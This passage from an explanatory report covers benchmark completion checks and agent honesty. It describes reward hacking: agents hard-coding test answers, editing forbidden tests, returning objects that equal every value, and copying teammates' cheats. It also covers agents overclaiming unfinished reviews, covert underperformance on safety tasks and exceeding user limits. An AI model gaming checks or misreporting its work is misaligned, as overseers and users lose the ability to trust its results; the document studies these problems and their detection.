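They suggest that tests with unstated rules could cover this case by scoring each question according to its context, so that a model has to judge how serious an error would be. That brings back the problem of deciding how heavily to penalise each error. Their three grades also don't fit a reply such as "I would guess 1912", which gives the user both an answer and a warning.

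A company that builds a product on a model is better placed than the product's users to state a threshold, because it can write the penalty for errors into the model's standing instructions. The I-CALM results suggest it should then check how often the model abstains, since the numbers in the instructions may have little effect.

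## How agents pass a completion check without doing the task correctly

Scoring rules for questions assume that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. For an agent's work, a completion check determines whether the task counts as done. Four kinds of check are common, and each can pass work that is wrong or unfinished.

| Completion check | What it examines | What a pass establishes | What can slip through |
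|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The program's output on chosen inputs | Those inputs give the expected outputs | Wrong behaviour on other inputs |
| Final database state | The records left when the agent stops | The records match the expected ones | False statements to the user, leaked information |
| Judging model | The agent's output, against a list of criteria | The judge found every criterion satisfied | Errors the judge overlooks |
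| Human reviewer | The finished work | One person found it acceptable | Faults that person didn't look for, convincing fakes |

### A program that stores the answers to its tests

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reproduces a small programming task and its 26 automated tests. The task is to write a function that extracts part of a text by counting the characters a reader sees. JavaScript's built-in function for this counts units of storage instead, and one emoji can take up several. A tulip emoji takes two units and a family of four takes 11. If a text begins with a tulip and someone requests the first character, the built-in function returns half the tulip, which appears as a meaningless symbol. The instructions therefore specify that the new function should not behave like the built-in one.

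Suppose an agent can read the tests. If its function just called the built-in one, 14 of the 26 tests would pass, because they use text such as "hello" or check only that the function exists. The other 12 would fail because they use emoji or Hindi. The agent could pass all 26 by storing the 12 expected answers, returning each one when its exact input appears, and calling the built-in function for any other input.

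| Text and request | Correct result | Result of the shortcut | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hello", first three characters | hel | hel | Yes |
| Tulip, pizza, pointing hand: second character | Pizza | Pizza, from the stored answers | Yes |
| Pizza, tulip: first character | Pizza | Half a pizza | No |

The function still can't handle emoji, which was the point of the task, but it gets the same test results as a correct program. Researchers call this shortcut reward hacking. METR prevented it in this case by not showing the agent the tests.

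### Tests that only a shortcut can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents take such shortcuts by altering the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, a function has to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions over the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would therefore pass none of the tasks.

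GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong expected result.

Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others recognised the test's input and returned the expected output, as in the emoji example. A few methods were more elaborate. One program counted how often the tests had called it so that it could return two different answers for the same input, and another returned an object that counts as equal to every value.

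The wording of the instructions made a large difference to cheating on the puzzles. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser instruction and 1% under the strict one, while OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% under the strict one. The wording did not significantly affect scores on the original puzzles. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, the strict wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

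Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

These models are from 2025, and real tests seldom contradict their instructions so plainly. The rates measure how often an agent takes a shortcut when it can't pass honestly, not what share of passes on ordinary tasks come from shortcuts.

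### Comparing database records

For agents that change bookings, orders or calendars, benchmark designers often specify what the final records should contain, and a program compares the agent's records with that specification. *WorkBench* checks 690 workplace requests against five databases in this way, according to the survey of earlier benchmarks in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026). The method accepts any sequence of actions that produces the right result. Some versions, such as AppWorld's, also fail an agent that makes changes nobody requested.

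The database records don't show what the agent told the user. Suppose a customer wants a refund that the airline's policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that explains the policy passes, but so does one that crashes before reading the request or one that promises a refund and never issues it. A designer can add a check on the messages, but they vary too much for a simple comparison and usually need a judge.

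### How reliable a judging model is

Koc and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to judge 90 of *ShellBench*'s 100 everyday tasks, which include choosing a restaurant and replying to a clinic. The model opens the files that the agent created or changed and rules on each criterion separately. Each task has between 5 and 13 criteria, and the agent must satisfy all of them.

People graded a sample of the same criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the 278 cases with a clear human verdict, the judge's verdict matched it 89.9% of the time. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people considered unmet and failed 16 of the 202 that they considered met. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. Because one failed criterion fails the whole task, a fairly small error rate can change many results.

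GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the 12 models tested. It finished third, 1.1 points behind the leader, so even slight favouritism by the judge could affect the order at the top.

A model may also learn to produce whatever a judge scores highly. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment described earlier, training kept raising the judge's score long after a stronger judge's score had begun to fall. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports the impression, based on his own use rather than measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where this differs from what the user wanted.

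### Code that passes the tests but isn't fit to merge

Maintainers of open-source software decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project's official code. METR has twice compared their standard with automated tests.

In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks and found none fit to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for a typical task. These findings come from only four cases, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

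METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether each came from a person or an AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by this figure, 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score was still about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests was not good enough to merge.

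Some of the rejected code only broke the project's style rules. Other changes damaged code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem. The difference matters to a buyer because an agent could correct bad style after one comment from a reviewer, while code that doesn't fix the problem has passed the tests without doing the task.

Agents had a single attempt, which is harsher than real work, where human developers usually revise after feedback. The review was more lenient than usual, though, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the problems, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

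The 68% figure also shows that human review is a weak completion check, because maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted.

### How the definition of success changes the score

Even with a fixed check, a completion rate depends on how many attempts an agent gets and which requirements count. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models under five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort and with three attempts each time. This gave 53,100 attempts, excluding one combination that they could not run. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model.

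| Definition of success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| A single attempt passes | 62.5% |
| At least one of three attempts passes | 75.1% |
| All three attempts pass | 48.8% |
| A single attempt passes, ignoring the criteria on sources and outdated information | 74.7% |

If every attempt at every task had the same 62.5% chance of passing, the agent would pass 95% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 24% all three times. The real figures are much closer together because the agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. On average, it passed about half of the tasks every time, about a quarter never, and the rest only sometimes.

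Which figure to use depends on who looks at the result. A person who can recognise a good result can run the agent three times and pick the best, so 75.1% is a fair estimate of their success rate. Someone who lets an agent send emails unattended can't choose between attempts, so they need to know how often it succeeds on every attempt.

The last row of the table comes from removing requirements. In one task, the user wants a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at, and a short note naming the files behind the decision about budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the agents didn't name the required files. A user who only cares about the restaurant would count 98% of the attempts as successes, while the benchmark's pass rate is 29%. That pass rate is defensible because the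 request mentioned the files, but an attempt fails for a missing file name just as it does for a booking at a closed restaurant.

An attempt can also fail despite a correct result if the agent breaks a safety requirement. Of the 26,151 attempts that satisfied every criterion for correctness, 2,589 (9.9%) broke a safety requirement. For example, an agent might be allowed to use a private calendar entry to choose a time for a clinic appointment, but fail because it disclosed the entry in its reply. If only correctness counted, the pass rate across all attempts would be 49% instead of 44%.

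Some of these safety failures are closer to omissions. In the tasks meant for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan for collecting a child from school, and an answer that didn't mention the child failed it. Koc and colleagues found that six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group could be failed just by not mentioning the issue, so the 9.9% figure overstates how often a correct attempt did something harmful.

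Partial credit changes scores even more. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long professional tasks, reports both a pass rate and an average score that includes partial credit. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of tasks but scores 77.4% with partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher pass rate than GPT-6 Astra, 43.4% to 42.6%, a difference of one task in 122. But GPT-6 Astra scores higher with partial credit, 73.1% to 71.6%.

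### How often agents cheat

Some recent models rarely cheat, but others do so in more than half of runs. In December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes the share of runs in which agents exploited a loophole, across 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

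According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks the target for an agent's cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheated on 0.8% of its tasks would still do so about four times in every 500.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the scenarios. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, even the lowest rate, Claude Opus 5.5's, was 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives 78% for Grok and 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek. The two tests broadly agree that Claude models cheat much less than Grok, but users should not expect the same rates in other work.

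Cheating also raises scores on benchmarks that were not designed to provoke it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to tests even while mentioning instructions not to. Each undetected case counts as a success. If an agent appeared to succeed on half of its tasks but had cheated on a tenth of those successes, its success rate without cheating would be 45%.

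### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's results, so one agent's faulty pass can affect many others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong and told them not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the faulty test.

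Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated if they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if they saw only honest work. Most of these agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model in the study and in two open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

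Vaid then varied what the agents knew about the check. When they were told that code which passed the visible tests was accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, with no example to copy. When they were not told this, 4 of 68 did. This suggests that agents treat a completion check as a sign of what is permitted, even when it conflicts with a written rule.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. One explanation is that a cheat in the record shows agents a method that works, however it is labelled. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, particularly when nobody had yet accepted the cheat.

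The evidence is less clear on how far cheating carries over to new work. When the same agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

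### Stricter checks and what they cost

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from storing their answers. When Zhong and colleagues did this, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them preserved their performance on the original tasks. It also stopped Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but an agent could still recognise a test's input and return a stored answer.

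An agent can pass even hidden tests by finding the solution elsewhere. METR discarded several runs from its 2025 study because the agent had found the original developer's code online. The AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same problem on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from public projects with published fixes.

Designers can also hold back some tests to catch code that works only on the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that these tests did little to improve the detection of cheating, while a judging model was highly effective in clear cases. Judging models do less well on complicated work. In Zhong and colleagues' study, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

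A stricter test may also reject good work. OpenAI points out in an analysis of faulty coding benchmarks that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject a different but equally valid solution. How often this happens varies. In METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified, the tests rejected code that maintainers would have accepted on only 1 of 27 problems.

A benchmark can instead measure whether code meets the maintainers' standard for merging, as Cognition's FrontierCode does. This covers faults that tests miss, such as unreadable code, but it takes skilled reviewers time, and their judgements vary. METR paid maintainers by the hour to review 343 short changes. Reviewing millions of attempts this way to train a model would be far too slow and expensive.

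According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, a submission to Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, earns nothing on the main pass rate if it invents a citation or gets another material fact wrong, however good the rest is.

Zero is still the lowest possible score, so the error penalty, as defined earlier for questions, is still zero. An agent that can't find a required citation fails if it leaves the citation out, but may pass if it invents one and the grader doesn't notice. The rule also works only if the grader checks every citation, which takes longer than checking whether the memo has any.

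### What imperfect checks still measure

METR says of its own results that benchmarks are still informative and can be used to compare models, but that a pass rate of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of real problems. In its 2026 study, newer models generally did better with the maintainers as well as on the tests. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

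The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators instead of automated tests. They compare an agent's work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or video animation, with a professional's, and count the share that is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and IT Brew reports around a fifth for the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Loopholes in software tests can't easily explain a rise of that size. But human evaluators can also be fooled, and the index's researchers have seen agents use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

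*ShellBench* also suggests that a flawed definition of success distorts models' scores more than their ranking. Ignoring the criteria on sources and outdated information raised the score of the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, from 18.8% to 38.4%, but no model moved more than one place.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee work of professional quality. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work and judged them against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

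A single organisation supplied the tasks and set the standard, so another employer might reach a different verdict. An employer choosing between two models with similar benchmark scores would learn more by giving both a few of its own tasks and having someone who knows the work grade the results.

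## Agents that report unfinished work as finished

When nobody checks an agent's work, its own report is often the only evidence that the task is done. A developer who leaves an agent working overnight usually reads its summary in the morning, not the full record of the files it opened and the commands it ran. A completion rate based on such reports counts a task as finished whenever the agent reports that it is, even if the work is incomplete.

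Suppose a company asks an agent to review 20 contracts and the agent opens only 14. If it reports that it reviewed all 20, it has overclaimed, because its own record shows that it didn't. If it lists the problems it found but doesn't mention the six unopened contracts, that is an omission, because the report contains nothing false but leaves out something the company needs to know. If the agent opens all 20 and reports a full review, but one was an outdated copy that it had no reason to suspect, it has made an honest mistake.

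A completion rate counts the overclaim, the omission and the honest mistake as successes. Comparing each report with the agent's record exposes the first two but not the honest mistake, because in that case the record supports the report. These distinctions don't depend on what the agent intended.

### Checking reports against the files agents read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents accurately report how much they have read. In its five scenarios, an agent has to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of cloud infrastructure, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. In each scenario, the files fit within every model's context window,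 the amount of text a model can take in at once. No tools were broken and no files were missing, so an agent could either finish the review or report what it had skipped.

Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own software, and four open models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

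The researchers counted a file as read if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line that appeared in no other file. Reading by subagents, the helpers to which an agent can delegate part of a job, also counted. This standard is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that met it for every file, the agent had seen less than half of the lines. An AI judge then compared each report with the list of unread files.

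Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. The table shows results for five of the models and the total.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted a gap | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
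| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

Grok-4.6 overclaimed less often than any other model, but in more than half of its runs it left files unread and didn't mention them. A test that counted only false statements would rank it the most honest of the twelve models.

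Someone who trusted every report that mentioned no gaps would count up to 87% of the runs as full reviews, but only 32% were, even by the lenient standard.

The researchers also planted one to four defects in each scenario. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that had read from every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Their higher miss rate comes partly from the proof review, where agents admitted gaps more often and the defects were harder to spot. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

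In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents in half of 1,200 runs and prohibited it in the other half. Agents completed the full review more often when they used subagents. When a review was incomplete despite the use of subagents, the agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The Claude models failed to disclose gaps more often with subagents than when working alone. One possible reason is that a coordinating agent sees its subagents' summaries and may pass on a false one without checking it.

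The scenarios were deliberately demanding because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce false reports. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and agents probably report shorter jobs more accurately. The researchers also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it.

### False claims in everyday coding work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from ordinary coding sessions, one from each session. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between coding agents and developers who work on public projects and agreed to be logged. The researchers, from Peking University and Microsoft, compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool output. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim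 that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims.

To see what kinds of false claims agents make, researchers classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the agent had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
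| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One audio component blamed for silence, without tests to rule out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version reported as "healthy" when the check had examined the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They cover only errors that users noticed, so claims that are harder to catch may be more common than the table suggests.

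Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes correctly and passed 225 tests, but the changes never reached the request it was supposed to update. A check based only on the tests would have passed both the work and the report. After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

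Besides overclaims, these "unfaithful" claims include conclusions that an agent's tests don't justify. One agent tested a plug-in against a simulated version of the program it was meant for and reported that the plug-in should start normally. The agent had run the test it described, but the plug-in froze as soon as the user tried it.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to read 4,788 sessions from the same collection and reports severe overselling in only 1.8% of them. Most of the difference from the 37% in the study by Yang and colleagues comes from counting only severe cases, since the judge found overselling of some kind in 34.7% of sessions.

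Transluce classed a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The judge also excluded cases from the severe group if the agent seemed to have believed its claim and had some basis for it. In one severe case, an agent used a tool to ask the user 16 questions, and the tool returned a blank every time. The agent then recorded 16 decisions that the user had never made, for other agents to follow. In a case that wasn't severe, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login.

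The two broader figures are close partly by coincidence, because the studies counted different things. Transluce's judge looked at everything an agent told the user during a session, while Yang and colleagues looked at a single report. But Yang and colleagues also counted faulty technical explanations, and Transluce left out claims that wouldn't mislead a reasonable user.

The rate also depends on whose sessions are examined. The same judge flagged overselling in 5.7% of 3,627 of Transluce's own coding sessions, and severe cases in 0.1%. The definition was the same, so the sixfold difference must come from the users, tasks and models. More than three quarters of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which is several versions old.

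### When "done" is an honest mistake

An agent can also declare a task finished because it misunderstood the result of its own actions. Yin, Guan and colleagues ran 519 tasks on copies of consumer websites, once normally and once with a change that made the task harder but still possible (*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, 2026). For example, a page might load slowly or fail to save a form. A program then checked the data stored by the website. These are the results on the altered sites for the six agents that received each page as text.

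| Agent's model | Declared the task finished | Failed, among tasks declared finished | Passed, among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99–100% | 54% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99–100% | 57% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99–100% | 65% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99–100% | 85% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 65% | 55% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 65% | 58% | 28.1% |

The first four agents have almost the same completion rate, although the best passed nearly three times as many tasks as the worst. The two Claude agents declared fewer tasks finished, but their declarations were no more reliable.

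Many of these failures are not overclaims. In about a sixth of the runs, the website reported success while changing nothing, and the agents failed 70% of those runs. One agent requested a return, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. Everything in its record indicated that the return had gone through. Agents can also declare a run finished without claiming success, as did the robot-controlling agents that called "done" to report failure.

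Human participants coped better with the changes, which suggests that it was realistic to expect checking. Their first-attempt pass rate fell by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, while the six agents' rates fell by an average of 22.9 points across all tasks. Yin and colleagues conclude that giving these agents more steps is unlikely to help much, because most of them already stop on their own. They think having an agent reload the relevant page before declaring the task finished is more promising.

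### The argument that training rewards apparent success

Honest mistakes don't explain why an agent would claim to have read a file it never opened. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, attributes this behaviour mainly to how developers grade tasks during reinforcement learning.

When a task is hard to check, the grader has to judge largely by appearances. An agent that skips a difficult part without saying so may then score as well as one that completes everything, and higher than one that admits to skipping it or one that tries and visibly fails. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the model learns to make its work look successful, and it then does the same for real users. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking".

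He thinks the behaviour comes mostly from habits that worked in training, combined with something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models are carrying out a deliberate plan to deceive.

Greenblatt's evidence is mainly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it while it was running. The model added new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones, so users still couldn't interrupt it. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's summary described the leftover code as a way to keep the program compatible with older software. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it replied that it hadn't.

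Greenblatt found that the models tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check, as his argument predicts. Their reports often included long lists of accomplishments, sometimes with tick marks, and mentioned gaps only in passing or not at all. The models also gave false excuses for stopping, such as a lack of time when there was no deadline.

He acknowledges that he uses the models in unusual ways and often can't tell whether a model's failure comes from bad habits or a lack of ability. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar problems to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. OverclaimBench adds to his case because it found false reports from several developers' newer models on tasks that a program could check.

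### Other possible causes

A less capable agent may not realise that its work is incomplete. That probably explains many of the failures on altered websites. It explains the OverclaimBench results less well, because opening a file is easy for all these models, and the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews. In the interruption example, the model may have realised that it hadn't finished only when Greenblatt's question prompted it to look back at its record, so the example doesn't show that it knew all along.

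Agents may also lose track of what they have done as the record grows. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window filled. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, tended to stop early when the window was about half to two thirds full. A long record may explain why agents stop, but not why their reports leave out the unfinished parts. On OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so agents can overclaim without a long record.

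The software around a model may also contribute to false reports, for example through instructions that encourage short summaries. False reports appeared in four programs on OverclaimBench, so no single program is responsible. The four open models all ran in Claude Code, and between 65% and 85% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. However, each commercial model ran only in its own developer's software, so the results can't separate the model's effect from the software's.

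Smyth and colleagues suggest another explanation, goal misgeneralisation. Perhaps the training tasks were so easy that the models always did the work they reported. Claiming to finish would then have earned the same reward as finishing, and a model could have learned only to claim. The false reports would appear later, on jobs where the work is tedious but the claim is still easy. Graders would never have rewarded a false report, whereas in Greenblatt's explanation they did so repeatedly.

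The researchers did not test which explanation is right. The following experiments could help to separate them.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | Give the agent an accurate list of the files it skipped before it writes its report | Most false claims disappear |
| Lost context | Keep the task the same but add irrelevant text to the agent's record | False claims increase with the length of the record |
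| Agent software | Run the same model in several programs | The rate changes with the program |
| Graders that reward apparent success | Train two copies of a model on the same hard tasks, with one grader that sees only the report and another that also sees the record | The copy whose grader sees only the report overclaims more |
| Claiming and doing coincided in training | Train a copy only on tasks it always completes, then give it long and tedious ones | It overclaims although no grader ever rewarded a false report |

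Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI finding on a related problem. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task was described as safety research, and about 16% when a matched task was described as capabilities research. The tasks were otherwise alike, so neither their difficulty nor a lack of ability can explain the gap. OpenAI's staff had also seen the model report obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. Like claims that unfinished work is finished, these reports were false, but they made the work look harder instead of more complete.

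Greenblatt's explanation currently has the most support. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In the contrastive-belief experiment described earlier, later versions of o3 increasingly did what they believed a grader wanted. But this evidence about training concerns only one model from 2025, and several of the causes could operate together.

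### Automatic checks on reports

The most direct remedy is to compare the report with the agent's record before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra to do this. It splits a report into separate claims, looks for evidence of each in the record, and checks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in their 339 cases. They tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and compared it with GPT-6 Astra simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

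| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 60% | 79% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |

One agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the list had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the simple request didn't. However, FaithDetector sometimes required too much evidence. For example, it rejected a claim that a standard command had created a file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

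The same researchers designed the detector and labelled the claims, so the detector may share some of their mistakes. It also misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, which is acceptable for a tool that helps a person decide what to check. However, Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

Greenblatt tried simpler checks. He gave the agent a checklist to complete before it stopped, but it often skipped steps and sometimes reported the list complete when it wasn't. Requiring a second AI to review the work helped more, though some reviewers accepted the first agent's misleading account even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He estimates that his combined measures solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another, but made the work slower and more bloated.

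### Training and instructions for honest reports

OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI found this reduced the problem. They add that the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews and explicitly claimed a full review in 48.4%.

This doesn't prove that the training failed, since nobody knows how those models would have behaved without it. The training may have taught agents to be honest about tasks they cannot do, while OverclaimBench tests tasks they can do but don't finish. Similarly, rewarding "I don't know" worked only when the training data included questions on which abstaining was right.

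A reward for honest reports could also make agents too cautious. If it only penalises false claims, the safest report claims almost nothing. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this with three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so qualified that it hides real progress. All three should get the same score for the task, and only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting.

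Changing an agent's instructions is much easier than retraining it, but the results have been mixed. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly and resist its tendency to stop early, it often stopped early anyway. He had more success reducing cheating. He stated exactly what counted as cheating and had the agents keep track of it and regularly review their work for it. This often prevented the worst cases, although the agents still overstated their progress in milder ways.

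The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to their system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

At least one company has cancelled a release partly because a model misreported its own work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October 2026. In internal tests, the model had sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done, and had continued with work without asking for permission. It was also less inclined than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a tension between making a model more persistent and keeping it within the limits that users set, so training an agent to leave less work unfinished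 can also make it more likely to exceed those limits.

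## Customer-service and usage figures that stand in for a solved problem

A company that uses AI for customer service usually knows how each conversation ended, but not whether the AI solved the customer's problem. Its performance figures are mostly based on how conversations ended.

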